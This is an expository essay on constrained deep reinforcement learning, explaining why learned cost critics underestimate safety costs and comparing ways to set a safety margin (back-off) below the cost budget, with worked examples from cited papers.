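# Training below the cost limit: safety margins in model-free deep reinforcement learning

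## Constrained reinforcement learning and the margin below the budget

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to make a sequence of decisions. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment and chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new state and gives the agent a number, the reward. The agent chooses actions according to a rule called its policy, written π, and training adjusts the policy to maximize the average return, where the return is the sum of rewards. Later rewards usually count slightly less than early ones, because each reward is multiplied by a discount factor γ, just below one, once for every step of delay.

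*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a general overview of the field, classifies methods by what the agent learns. Model-based methods learn how the environment responds to actions, then plan with that model. Model-free methods learn a policy, a prediction of the return, or both directly from experience, without a model. Deep reinforcement learning uses neural networks to represent these functions.

Many tasks have a safety requirement as well as a reward. For example, a robot should walk fast without falling over. Constrained reinforcement learning lets a designer set a budget for unwanted behavior and trains the agent to maximize reward within it. But the agent has to estimate its own safety cost, and the estimate is often too low. Some practitioners therefore train against a stricter limit than the one they need. Researchers disagree about how large this safety margin should be and what should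 determine it.

### The constrained problem

The usual formal model is the constrained Markov decision process, which *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits, like most of the literature, to a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, a reward function and a discount factor. The constrained version adds a cost function, which charges the agent a number (normally zero or more) at each step, and a budget d. Write J_R(π) for the expected return of a policy and J_C(π) for its expected cumulative cost. The problem is then:

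maximize J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d.

*Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026) gives a simple example. Simulated robots earn reward on a locomotion task, and each step has a cost of 1 if the robot exceeds a speed threshold and 0 otherwise. An episode (one complete run) lasts 1,000 steps and the budget is 5, so a robot may exceed the threshold on at most five steps per episode on average.

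A larger cost budget usually allows a higher return, so the best policy within the budget uses all of it, with J_C(π) = d. If the agent trains to this limit and underestimates its cost, it exceeds the budget by the amount of the underestimate.

Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies on eight benchmark tasks with 25 different fixed weights on cost and plotted return against the resulting cost. Return rose with cost on all eight tasks, apart from small stretches on two that may be artefacts of smoothing. They also trained policies with the weight adjusted automatically. In a task where a simulated point robot drives to goals among hazards, two such methods finished at average costs of 25.5 and 30.8, against a limit of 25. Not every run uses its full budget, though. On another task,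 a policy with a fixed weight chosen for the same limit ended at a cost of 4.75.

### The cost critic and the multiplier

An agent needs an estimate of J_C to keep J_C within its limit. In most deep methods, this estimate comes from a neural network called the cost critic, which predicts the cumulative cost of taking a given action in a given state and following the policy from then on. A separate reward critic does the same for reward.

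After each step, the algorithm moves the critic's prediction towards a target, which is the cost the agent just incurred plus γ times the critic's prediction for the next state and action. The critic can therefore learn before an episode ends, but an error about one state spreads to the predictions for every state that leads there.

Next the algorithm has to trade reward against cost. The standard device is a Lagrange multiplier λ, a non-negative weight on cost, which turns the constrained problem into an unconstrained one:

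min over λ ≥ 0, max over π, of J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d).

For a policy over budget the bracket is positive, and a growing λ makes that policy look ever worse. For a policy under budget the bracket is negative and the minimizing λ is zero, so only reward counts. In practice the algorithm alternates. It improves the policy for the current λ, then adjusts λ by a small step:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C(π) − d)),

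where η is a learning rate. Cost above the limit raises the weight and cost below the limit lowers it.

The example code in *Lagrangian Methods*, a documentation page for the open-source library SafePO, uses a limit of 25, a starting λ of 0.001, a learning rate of 0.035 and a measured episode cost of 50. With these values, the plain rule above raises λ to 0.876 in one step. SafePO then scores an action by taking its reward advantage (how much better than average it is), subtracting λ times its cost advantage, and dividing by λ + 1. Cost would then carry about 47% of the weight in the score, up from about 0.1%.

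This loop is sensitive to its settings. *Lagrangian Methods*, in the documentation of the OmniSafe library, warns that a large starting λ or a large learning rate can leave the agent with little reward, while small ones may let it break the constraint. The loop also lags, because the rule adds up past violations. λ keeps rising until cost falls below the limit, and by then it is too high. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* equates this behaviour with integral control in engineering and damps the swings by adding terms that react to the current violation and its rate of change.

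The update rule requires a value for J_C(π), and how an algorithm gets that value depends on whether it is on-policy or off-policy. On-policy methods learn only from data the current policy has just produced, then discard it. Off-policy methods store past experience in a replay buffer and keep learning from it, including data from much earlier policies.

Off-policy learning needs far fewer interactions with the environment than on-policy learning, which matters when each interaction is slow or dangerous. Yet most safe reinforcement learning is on-policy. Li and colleagues explain that an on-policy method can enforce the constraint directly at each update, because it updates the same policy that gathers the data.

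OmniSafe's implementation of PPO-Lagrangian, a common on-policy algorithm, updates λ using the agent's actual episode costs. *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2024) proposes an off-policy algorithm that updates λ using the cost critic's predictions, averaged over a batch from the replay buffer.

The effect of critic errors depends on how the algorithm updates λ. Suppose the critic underestimates cost by the same amount everywhere. If the algorithm updates λ from measured costs, the error is harmless, because a constant offset does not change how actions rank by cost and λ still responds to the true total. If it updates λ from the critic, it settles where the estimate equals d, and the true cost exceeds d by exactly the size of the error. Wu and colleagues make the same point by contrasting the two critics. A reward critic can be badly off and still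 useful so long as it ranks actions correctly, whereas the algorithm has to compare the cost estimate with an absolute number.

Budgets such as 5 or 25 normally refer to the undiscounted total cost over an episode, but a critic with γ = 0.99 predicts a discounted sum. If cost accrues evenly over 1,000 steps, a total of 5 corresponds to a discounted sum of about 0.5. The budget and any margin therefore have to be on the same scale as the critic's predictions before they are compared.

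### The back-off

Let J_C(π) be the true cost of a policy π and Ĵ_C(π) its estimated cost. The cost shortfall, u(π) = J_C(π) − Ĵ_C(π), is positive when the estimate is too low. The designer sets the training limit below the budget by an amount b, called the back-off. With a budget of 25 and a back-off of 3, the algorithm trains against a limit of 22.

The word comes from process control. *Chance Constrained Policy Optimization for Process Control and Optimization* (Petsagkourakis, Sandoval and colleagues, 2020) writes a constraint on a chemical process as g ≤ 0 and tightens it to g + b ≤ 0, with a separate b for each constraint at each time step. A budget on cumulative cost needs only a single b.

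Lowering the limit is the same thing as raising the estimate, since

Ĵ_C(π) ≤ d − b exactly when Ĵ_C(π) + b ≤ d.

The multiplier update also shows that adding a constant b to the cost estimate is equivalent to lowering the limit by b. An estimated cost of 50 against a limit of 22 and an estimated cost of 53 against a limit of 25 both give a gap of 28, so λ moves by the same step. The choice between the two methods matters only when the addition varies across states and actions. A constant has no slope, so it affects the policy only through λ, while a varying addition also raises the estimated cost of some actions more than others and steers the policy away from them.

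When does the margin work? Suppose training ends with the estimate exactly at the training limit, Ĵ_C(π) = d − b. The true cost is then d − b + u(π), and this stays within the budget if and only if

u(π) ≤ b.

In the example, a shortfall of 2.5 gives a true cost of 24.5, which is within the budget, while a shortfall of 5 gives 27, which exceeds it. If the estimate ends below the training limit, a somewhat larger shortfall is tolerable. The margin has to cover the shortfall of the final policy. A shortfall measured on an earlier policy, or on one trained with a different b, is only evidence about the final policy's shortfall, because changing the limit changes the policy that training produces and with it the critic's error.

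A margin also reduces reward, by an amount that varies widely between tasks. With the plain multiplier update, Spoor and colleagues' goal-seeking robot earned an average return of 22.8 under a limit of 25 but only 6.6 under a limit of 10. With a budget of 25, a back-off of 15 would therefore have lost about 70% of the return. When the same robot had to circle an area, the two limits gave returns of 41.8 and 42.4, a difference well within the noise, so the same back-off would have lost no detectable return. Petsagkourakis and colleagues add that too large a back-off can leave no feasible policy. Spoor and colleagues ask whether practitioners should train with stricter limits, because individual runs may break a limit that the average respects.

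### Three gaps a margin may have to cover

People use a margin to cover quite different things, and I think much of the confusion about how big it should be comes from not distinguishing between them.

Designers ask a margin to cover quite different things, and the right size depends on which of them they have in mind.

The budget limits the average cost per episode, so even the optimal policy of a constrained Markov decision process may exceed it in individual episodes, as Yang, Jin and colleagues (2024) point out in *Risk-Aware Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Non-Stationary Policies*. For example, if the budget d is 25 and the cost per episode is roughly normal with a standard deviation of 5, a policy with a mean cost of 25 satisfies J_C(π) ≤ d but exceeds the budget in about half its episodes.

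Suppose the designer wants a violation rate (the share of episodes that break the limit) of 5%. The mean cost then has to be 1.645 standard deviations below 25, at about 16.8, which is a back-off of 8.2. A 1% rate needs a mean near 13.4. Critic error doesn't cause this back-off, since u(π) = 0 throughout. A critic that predicts only the average cost can't help set the back-off either, because it gives no information about how much costs vary between episodes.

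Real costs can be far from normally distributed. *Saute RL* (2022) reports costs during training for a simulated car that drives to goals. With constrained policy optimization, a well-known on-policy method, the average episode cost was 16.75, but the worst tenth of episodes had costs of 53 or more and the worst hundredth 73 or more. A more risk-averse method averaged only 1.02, but its worst hundredth still had costs of 39 or more. With a budget of 25, the second method's average would be well below the limit, but at least one episode in a hundred would exceed it. Methods with a chance constraint address this variation directly by requiring the violation rate to stay below a stated probability.

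Error in the cost critic is a separate problem from scatter in episode costs. Wu and colleagues measured it by running the current policy for 100 test episodes, averaging the discounted cost, and comparing the result with the critic's prediction. On both of their example tasks, a plain off-policy method severely underestimated its cost and satisfied the constraint poorly, because training favours actions whose cost the critic underestimates. If every episode costs exactly 28 and the critic predicts 25, the agent exceeds a budget of 25 every time and needs a back-off of 3.

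When both problems are present, the back-off is the sum of the two allowances. With a standard deviation of 5, a shortfall of 3 and a 5% target, the true mean must be 16.8, so the estimate must be 13.8 and the back-off 11.2.

A cost function can also be misspecified, meaning that it fails to measure the harm it was meant to measure. *Reinforcement Learning* describes the same problem with rewards, where an agent maximizes exactly what the user wrote down but the result is not what the user wanted. The speed-limited robots show how this could happen with costs. Each step over the threshold costs 1, whether the robot is slightly over the limit or at twice the limit. If the risk of injury grows with speed, a policy can become steadily more dangerous while staying at five speeding steps per episode.

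A back-off would help a little in that case, because it reduces the number of speeding steps. It would not stop a robot from knocking over a bystander at a permitted speed. The shortfall u measures the difference between an estimate and the true value of the written cost function, so it can be zero even when the harm is large.

### Four positions on setting the margin

The simplest approach is to subtract a fixed amount from the budget before training. A second varies the margin with critic disagreement. Wu and colleagues train several cost critics and estimate the cost as their mean prediction plus k times their standard deviation, an upper confidence bound. A third, used by Petsagkourakis and colleagues, searches for the smallest back-off at which measured violations meet a target. A fourth leaves the limit at d and corrects the cost estimate. In *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained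 Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026), the algorithm adds an extra cost near remembered high-cost states and raises the weight on it when the estimate is too low.

These approaches do not all address the same gap. Disagreement margins and corrected estimates address the critic's error but are not designed to control how much cost varies between episodes. Tuning to measured violations accounts for both, provided that the test episodes resemble deployment. A fixed offset covers whichever gaps its designer considered when choosing it. None of the four detects a misspecified cost, because all of them take the cost function as given.

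## Why learned cost estimates come out too low

Proponents of all four positions accept that a learned cost estimate tends to fall below the true cost. This happens because an agent that looks for actions with low estimated cost will mostly find actions whose estimates are too low, even if the critic's errors average zero.

### Picking the lowest of several noisy estimates

Suppose an agent can choose among several actions in some state. Write Q_C(a) for the true cumulative cost of action a, and let the critic predict Q̂_C(a) = Q_C(a) + ε_a, where the error ε_a averages zero. The agent takes the action with the lowest prediction. The lowest prediction is never higher than the prediction for any particular action, so on average it is no higher than that action's true cost. This holds for every action, including the cheapest, and therefore

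E[min_a Q̂_C(a)] ≤ min_a Q_C(a).

In 1993, Sebastian Thrun and Anton Schwartz analysed the corresponding bias for reward, where the highest of several noisy estimates is too high on average. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the same effect in decision analysis. It also occurs when a designer trains several policies and keeps the one with the best estimates.

The gap depends on the noise and the number of actions. Suppose all actions have the same true cost and each estimate has an independent normal error with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the lowest estimate is 0.56 below the true cost with 2 actions, 1.54 below with 10 and 2.51 below with 100. Doubling the standard deviation doubles these gaps. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* gives the three figures as expected maxima, and they also apply to the lowest estimate because the normal distribution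 is symmetric.

The errors do not have to be independent for the lowest cost estimate to be too low. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) proved a lower bound on the overestimation of reward that assumes instead that the errors sum to zero across the actions in a state. Applied to cost, the bound implies that with ten equally costly actions and a mean squared error of 1, the lowest estimate is at least 0.33 too low.

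Real actions differ in cost, which shrinks the gap. Suppose two actions have true costs 2 apart, with the same unit noise in their estimates. The lower estimate is on average only 0.05 below the true cost of the lower-cost action. But the agent sometimes picks the higher-cost action by mistake, so the lower estimate is on average 0.21 below the true cost of the action it picks. The shortfall u corresponds to the 0.21, because a margin has to cover the policy the agent actually follows.

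A Lagrangian agent maximizes estimated reward minus λ times estimated cost, so the larger λ is, the more strongly it favors actions whose costs are underestimated. With ten equally good actions and independent unit noise in both estimates, the chosen action's cost estimate is unbiased at λ = 0, but too low by 0.15 at λ = 0.1 and by 1.09 at λ = 1. The bias is therefore largest when the agent has been over budget and λ is high.

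Most robots choose from a continuous range of actions, and their algorithms don't search it for the minimum. They adjust the policy slightly in the direction that improves the critic's estimate. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, proved that small steps of this kind inflate reward estimates, and Gao, Ding and colleagues, in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, restated the argument for cost. Compare two policies, each one small step from the current one. The policy π̂ follows the slope of the estimated cost, and π follows the slope of the true cost. The estimate for π̂ is no higher than the estimate for π, while the true cost of π̂ is no lower than that of π. If the critic doesn't overestimate π on average, then

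Q̂_C(π̂) ≤ Q̂_C(π) ≤ Q_C(π) ≤ Q_C(π̂).

The algorithm therefore underestimates the cost of the policy it adopts, π̂, or at best estimates it correctly. The middle inequality is an assumption, and it fails if the critic is pessimistic enough. Designers can break it deliberately by adding a bonus to the cost estimate where critics disagree, or an extra cost near remembered dangers.

### How bootstrapping builds up the error

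The critic's targets include its own predictions for the next state, a practice called bootstrapping, so a small error at each step can grow into a large one.

Suppose that selection lowers the next-state estimate by m on average, in every state. Let B be the constant bias at which the critic's estimates settle. The next-state estimate is already off by B, selection takes away another m, and the target discounts the total by γ. So B must satisfy

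B = γ(B − m), which gives B = −γm/(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.99 and m = 0.1, B is −9.9. If the critic starts unbiased, its bias is −0.099 after one round of updates, −0.197 after two and about −6.3 after a hundred. With γ = 0.9 and the same m, B is only −0.9, because the critic gives less weight to later costs.

Fujimoto and colleagues reach the same accumulation without assuming a constant bias. Each update leaves some residual error δ between the estimate and its target. Unrolling the recursion shows that the critic learns the discounted sum of future rewards minus the discounted sum of future residuals. For cost, that is

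Q̂_C(s_t, a_t) = E[ Σ γ^(i−t) (c_i − δ_i) ].

A constant residual of 0.099 adds up to 9.9.

A budget of 25 is about 2.5 on the critic's discounted scale, so a bias of −9.9 is about four times the size of the budget. An m of 0.025 would make the estimate too low by the whole budget. With ten equally costly actions, noise with a standard deviation of only 0.016 in each estimate produces an m that large.

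Practical critics need not reach these figures, because the calculation assumes that:

- every state has the same m, and the noise never averages out;
- the agent always takes the lowest estimate;
- the episode never ends;
- no new data corrects the actions that look too cheap.

Relaxing the second assumption reduces the bias. *Gradual Transition from Bellman Optimality Operator to Bellman Operator* (2025) reports a reward-based simulation with zero-mean noise in the next-state values. Updates that took the maximum learned faster but settled above the optimal values. The paper argues that averaging over the actions a policy would take is less biased. Many off-policy critics average this way, but the policy has already shifted towards actions with low estimated costs, so some of the selection bias remains.

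### Why cost suffers more than reward

A reward critic can be useful despite its errors if it ranks actions correctly, but van Hasselt and colleagues point out that real errors differ from state to state and distort the ranking. On Atari games, they found that a standard algorithm's scores dropped when its overestimation began. Uneven errors distort a cost critic's ranking too, and its estimates must also be accurate relative to an absolute limit.

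*Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains why small errors in that comparison between cost and budget matter so much. For a fixed policy with mean cost c and budget d, the nonnegative multiplier λ is chosen to minimize λ(d − c), which is linear in λ. If c is below d, the minimizing λ is zero. If c is above d, no finite λ minimizes it. Suppose the budget is 25, the true cost is 25.5 and the critic's estimate is 24.5. The multiplier should grow without limit, but minimizing with the critic's estimate sets it to zero.

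Practical algorithms change λ in small steps, which makes the switch less abrupt but does not correct its direction. With the learning rate of 0.035 from the SafePO example, a cost-estimate error of 4% of the budget makes each update lower λ by 0.0175 when it should raise it by the same amount. Better estimates would not remove all the instability, because the abrupt switch at the limit occurs even when the cost estimate is exact.

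Methods that correct overestimated reward can make cost estimates worse. Fujimoto and colleagues train two reward critics and learn from the lower prediction. Doing the same for cost would deepen the underestimate, so a cost critic should learn from the higher prediction.

### Measured underestimation

The theory predicts the sign of the error but not its size. To measure the size, researchers compare the learned estimate with the true cost of the current policy, which they approximate by running that policy many times.

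Wu and colleagues checked SAC-Lag against 100 test episodes. SAC-Lag combines soft actor-critic, a widely used off-policy algorithm, with a Lagrange multiplier. It severely underestimated cost, which fits the minimization argument. Wu and colleagues add that underestimation should be worse off-policy because the critic learns from data that earlier policies gathered, so its estimates for the current policy's actions are noisier.

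Gao and colleagues examined two on-policy methods, constrained policy optimization (CPO) and PID Lagrangian. CPO limits the size of each policy update and predicts whether the update will break the constraint. PID Lagrangian is the damped version of the multiplier update. They compared cost estimates for various states with averages over 1,000 episodes under the current policy. Both methods consistently and significantly underestimated cost across several environments, so off-policy data can't be the whole explanation.

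The number of episodes matters because episode costs vary widely. In *SGPC*, Liu, Zhang and Cong (2026) evaluated SAC-Lag on a task where a point robot drives to goals. The average episode cost was 21.3, with a standard deviation of 24.4. With that spread, the standard error of the average is 2.4 over 100 episodes and 0.8 over 1,000. A 100-episode test can reveal a severe shortfall, but it would be a poor basis for choosing between back-offs of 2 and 4.

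Neither experiment separates the minimization bias from other causes of low estimates, such as sparse costs. Li and colleagues tracked the critic's error on five navigation tasks in which robots only occasionally incur a cost. Early in training, the estimates were too low and the agents exceeded the cost limit. They concluded that underestimation, rather than exploration, was the main bottleneck on these tasks. A critic trained on few costly events is likely to predict low costs, even if the agent doesn't select actions for their low estimates.

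Wu and colleagues had the same problem on a navigation task where a robot presses buttons. They used an upper confidence bound to make the cost estimate deliberately high, but it still did not overestimate cost early in training, which they attribute to sparse costs. Several critics trained on too few costly events can produce similar estimates that are all wrong.

### What on-policy methods gain by measuring cost

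On-policy methods underestimate cost as well, but the error does less damage because they also measure the current policy's cost directly. CPO-style methods choose the next policy under a constraint of the form

J_C(π_k) + (predicted change in cost) ≤ d,

where π_k is the current policy. The method estimates J_C(π_k) from episodes that π_k has just completed. The critic supplies only the predicted change, which depends on how much worse or better each action is than the policy's average. If the critic underestimates every action in a state by the same amount, the error cancels out of that difference.

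A Lagrangian method that updates λ from measured costs is similarly protected, because λ keeps rising until the measured cost falls to the limit, regardless of the critic's predictions.

The protection is incomplete because the critic still determines which actions appear to have low cost, so between measurements the policy can drift towards actions whose costs are underestimated. The measured cost is also noisy when a batch contains few episodes, and it is the cost of the policy before the update, not after it.

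On-policy methods also need more data to provide this protection. Liu and colleagues trained on-policy and off-policy methods for the same number of environment steps, between one and three million depending on the task, with a cost limit of 25. The on-policy method CPO finished with an average cost above the limit on six of eight tasks, compared with four of eight for the off-policy method SAC-Lag. They caution that on-policy methods may need more steps to stabilize, so the comparison is weak evidence about their final performance. The results do suggest that methods that measure cost directly can still exceed the limit when data is scarce.

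Off-policy methods can also use measured costs to correct some of the underestimate. Liu and colleagues estimate the critic's offset by subtracting the measured discounted cost of the current training epoch from the critic's average prediction. If the critic predicts 2.2 on average and the measured cost is 2.5, the offset is −0.3, and removing it raises every prediction by 0.3. The correction assumes that the critic's error is nearly the same everywhere. It also compares averages over different states with different amounts of time remaining, so Liu and colleagues describe it as a heuristic, not an unbiased estimate. They apply it only when searching for safer actions to guide the policy, and their λ update still uses the uncorrected critic.

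## The case for a fixed offset

A fixed offset asks very little of the designer, who picks b once and leaves the rest of the algorithm alone.

Anyone who reviews the agent can see the size of a fixed offset b and check whether it covers a measured shortfall u (u ≤ b). The offset needs no extra neural networks. Because b is the same for every action, the policy can't shrink its margin by choosing different actions, as it might if a network produced the margin.

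The fixed offset also has theoretical support. The reward lost by using it is bounded, and several algorithms with proofs of zero constraint violation lower the limit by an amount the designer calculates in advance.

### What an offset costs in reward

Suppose that some policy π₀ has cost d − ξ, which is below the limit d by ξ. This assumption is called strict feasibility, or Slater's condition. Let π* be the best policy within the limit, and let b be at most ξ.

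The proof uses state-action frequencies, which are how often a policy takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. A policy's return is the sum over all state-action pairs of frequency times reward, and its cost is the same sum with per-step cost in place of reward. A weighted average of two policies' frequencies therefore gives the same weighted average of their returns and of their costs.

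Give π₀ a weight of b/ξ and π* the remaining 1 − b/ξ. The cost of the blend is

(1 − b/ξ) J_C(π*) + (b/ξ)(d − ξ) ≤ (1 − b/ξ) d + (b/ξ)(d − ξ) = d − b,

and its return is

J_R(π*) − (b/ξ)(J_R(π*) − J_R(π₀)).

The blend satisfies the training limit, so the best policy under that limit has at least as high a return as the blend. The offset therefore lowers the return by at most b/ξ times the gap in return between π* and π₀.

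For example, if the budget is 25 and the safe policy π₀ has a cost of 5, then ξ = 20. An offset of 5 lowers the best achievable reward by at most a quarter of the reward gap between π* and π₀. If π* earns a reward of 20 and π₀ earns 4, the best policy under a cost limit of 20 earns at least 16. One way to blend the two policies is to use π₀ in a randomly chosen quarter of episodes and π* in the rest, which gives an average cost of at most 20. Averaging their action probabilities in each state would not give the same result, because the policies visit states at different rates.

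The multiplier gives a lower bound on the lost return. Let λ* be the multiplier at the optimum for budget d. π* maximizes J_R(π) − λ*(J_C(π) − d), and the maximum is J_R(π*). A policy with cost at most d − b therefore has return at most J_R(π*) − λ*b, so the offset lowers return by at least λ*b. If λ* is 0.5 in the example, an offset of 5 lowers return by between 2.5 and 4 units. If λ* is zero, the budget isn't limiting return, and a small offset may not reduce it. That could be why Spoor and colleagues' circling robot lost no detectable return under a stricter limit.

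These bounds compare the best possible policies, and trained policies can do worse. If a goal-seeking robot can stand still at no cost and for no reward, then ξ is 25 under a cost limit of 25, and an offset of 15 should leave at least 40% of the best return. Spoor and colleagues' robot kept only about 29% when its limit fell from 25 to 10. Part of the difference may come from noise between runs, or from the run with the looser limit exceeding that limit. The algorithm may also learn less well under a tight limit, which the bound does not cover.

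### How theory sets the offset

The usual method is to prove a bound on how far an algorithm can exceed its limit, then lower the limit by that bound. The designer must know both the bound and ξ, because an offset larger than ξ might leave no feasible policy.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Optimization for Constrained MDPs with Provable Fast Global Convergence*, apply this recipe to an algorithm that alternates policy and multiplier updates for K rounds. They first prove that the average cost over the rounds exceeds the limit by at most a constant divided by K. Their variant PMD-PD-Zero then lowers the limit by B/K, where B depends on ξ and the other features of the problem. Once K is at least 2B/ξ, so that the offset is at most half of ξ, the average violation is zero. If B were 100, the offset for ten thousand rounds would be 0.01.

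They prove that this offset lowers the return by at most 2B/(Kξ(1 − γ)), the same as the blending bound. This is the offset B/K divided by ξ and multiplied by 2/(1 − γ), the largest possible gap in return when each step's reward lies between −1 and 1.

However, the proof assumes that the algorithm can evaluate every policy exactly. The offset compensates for the lag in the multiplier, but not for errors in cost estimates. When the same authors estimate costs from samples, they prove only that the violation is small, not that it is zero.

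*Policy-based Primal-Dual Methods for Convex Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Ying, Guo and colleagues, 2022) extends the idea to a wider class of objectives and constraints. Its algorithm, PDPG-0, uses an offset proportional to T^(−1/3), where T is the number of iterations, because the proven bound on the violation shrinks at that rate. Halving the offset therefore takes eight times as many iterations. The guarantee also holds on average over iterations and requires an offset smaller than ξ.

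An offset can cover estimation error too. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, study an agent that learns over K episodes of H steps, in a world with S states and A actions, where each step costs between 0 and 1. Their algorithm OptPess-PrimalDual deliberately uses low cost estimates to encourage exploration. All of its caution comes from a term ε_k that it adds to the cost in episode k, so that the constraint becomes J_C(π) + ε_k ≤ d, with

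ε_k = 5H² √(S³A) · (L_k + 1) / √(k L_k), where L_k = log(k/δ′).

The small number δ′ depends on the size of the problem and the failure probability the designer will accept. The offset shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√k, but the designer knows the whole schedule before training begins.

The proof sums the overspending across episodes. In each episode the algorithm changes λ by the estimated cost plus ε_k minus d, and it never lets λ fall below zero. In total, estimated costs therefore exceed the budget by at most the final λ minus the sum of the offsets. True costs can also exceed the estimates, but Liu, Zhou and colleagues prove that these errors total at most about 8H²√(S³A·K·L_K). The offsets add up to about 10H²√(S³A·K·L_K), enough to cancel both the errors and the growth of λ. The total overspend therefore stays below a constant, however long training continues.

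That constant can be very large, because the algorithm can overspend in early episodes. In a small problem with 10 states, 4 actions, 10 steps per episode and a 5% probability of failure, the offset in the first episode is about 127,000, although no policy can cost more than 10. No policy meets the tightened constraint, and the low cost estimates for untried actions can lead the agent to break the real limit while it explores. If a safe policy costs 5 less than the budget, the offset takes about six billion episodes to fall to half of that gap. From then on, the loss of reward in each episode is at most ε_k·H/ξ, which is the blending bound with H as the largest possible gap in return. The designer needs to know the cost of a strictly safe policy, but not the policy itself.

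These guarantees also allow a policy under the limit to cancel out one over it. Yu, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism*, point out that an algorithm can alternate above and below its limit and still have zero total violation. With a budget of 25, policies whose costs alternate between 15 and 35 average exactly 25, but half of them are 10 over. Their algorithm keeps the expected cost within budget in every episode. It needs a policy already known to be safe and a margin that depends on how often the agent has tried each action in each state. A fixed margin does not give this stronger guarantee.

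Chen, Zhang and Wen (2022), in *A Near-Optimal Primal-Dual Method for Off-Policy Learning in CMDP*, prove a result for one final policy, instead of an average, when the agent learns from a fixed set of stored data. They tighten each constraint by κ by subtracting (1 − γ)κ from the safety score at every step, which adds up to κ over a discounted run. They set κ = 5φε, where φ = ξ(1 − γ) measures how far under budget a policy can go, and ε is the accuracy they want in the return. With high probability, the final policy satisfies every constraint, and its return is within a constant multiple of ε of the best. The data needed grows with 1/ε², so halving the offset takes four times as much data.

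This result also requires strict feasibility with a known gap, and it requires stored data that cover the actions an optimal policy takes. Chen and colleagues show that strict feasibility is necessary, because without it every algorithm has some problem on which its expected violation shrinks no faster than 1/√N, where N is the number of samples.

Sometimes the cost limit itself is uncertain, for example when a self-driving car enters a country with different traffic laws. *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment* (Zuo and He, 2025) estimates the limit from observations and can tighten it by a confidence radius, which shrinks as observations accumulate. The total violation still grows with the square root of the number of episodes, so the average violation per episode shrinks towards zero without reaching it.

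### Why the formulas don't carry over to deep learning

Deep reinforcement learning has no usable bound on the error. The formula for ε_k depends on the number of states, because the agent learns about each state separately. A simulated point robot in the Safety Gym benchmark observes 12 continuous quantities, and dividing each into ten ranges would give 10¹² states. After 10,000 episodes of 1,000 steps, ε_k would still be more than 10²³, compared with a budget of 25. A neural network does far better by generalizing between similar states, but nobody can calculate in advance how large its error will be on states it has rarely seen.

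A bound does exist for on-policy methods that limit the size of each update. In *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, Gao and colleagues prove that, with their extra cost near remembered dangers, the next policy satisfies

J_C(π_{k+1}) ≤ d − I + √(2h)·γ·ε_C / (1 − γ)².

Here, I is the total discounted extra cost, h is the allowed size of the policy change, and ε_C is the largest average cost advantage of the new policy in any state. The extra cost I plays the same role as a back-off, so the designer could in principle choose b to cover the last term.

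With their settings of h = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the last term is about 1,400 times ε_C. The budget of 25 is only about 2.5 on the critic's scale, so this b would be smaller than the budget only if ε_C were below about 0.0018. The bound also uses the true cost advantages, so it doesn't account for the critic's errors, which the offset is meant to cover.

A designer can therefore learn from theory that lowering the limit can work and how much this can reduce reward, but not how large the offset should be for a neural network.

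### How designers pick a number

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017), which introduced the CPO algorithm, tested a method similar to a fixed offset. It trained policies on a shaped version of the cost and scored them on the true cost. Shaping almost completely made up for CPO's approximation errors, although CPO nearly satisfied the constraint without it. Because the shaped cost depends on states and actions, it can steer the policy as well as tighten the limit. The experiment supports training against a stricter target than the real one, but it doesn't test a constant offset.

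The same paper also reports results for agents trained with a fixed penalty on cost instead of an adaptive one. On a task where a four-legged robot runs in a circle, a penalty weight of 1 produced policies with very high costs, while a weight of 5 produced policies that never learned to earn reward. An offset is easier to choose than a penalty weight because it is in the same units as the budget and the algorithm still adjusts λ. If an offset of 3 is too small, the designer can see from the measured cost how much to add.

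Without a bound, the obvious source for b is the overshoot in earlier runs. For example, the two automatic methods that Spoor and colleagues ran on the goal-seeking task overshot the limit by 0.5 and 5.8. A designer who copies either number to a new algorithm or task assumes the error will be about the same. A cautious designer could take the larger number and use the blending bound to check how much return it might give up. With a safe policy at cost 5, an offset of 5.8 gives up at most 29% of the return gap.

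### An experiment with constants

Gao and colleagues report an experiment that seems to count against fixed offsets. They replaced their learned extra cost with constants of 3, 5 and 15. Return was lower than with the full method, and violations were more frequent with a constant of 5 than with 3. They conclude that adding a larger number to the cost estimate does not necessarily make an agent safer, and that their method works because it raises the estimate where the danger is.

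What the experiment says about offsets depends on where the constants went. According to the figure caption, Gao and colleagues added them to the cost value function, not subtracted them from the limit. The appendix gives no formula or scale. There are at least three possibilities, and they have very different effects:

- **The constant raises the estimate that the algorithm compares with the limit.** This is a true back-off. If the constants are on the same scale as the limit of 25, the training limits are 22, 20 and 10.
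- **The constant replaces the extra cost at every step.** A cost of 3 per step adds up to 300 over a long discounted run. At full weight, no policy could meet a limit of 25.
- **The constant raises the predicted value of every state.** This loosens the limit.

The third possibility follows from the way the method calculates advantages. The cost advantage of an action is c + γV(s′) − V(s), where V is the predicted cost from a state, s is the current state and s′ is the next one. Adding m to every prediction changes the advantage by −(1 − γ)m. The method divides the average advantage by 1 − γ before adding it to the measured cost, so the predicted cost of the new policy falls by m. A constant of 5 would then act like a limit of 30, and a constant of 3 like a limit of 28.

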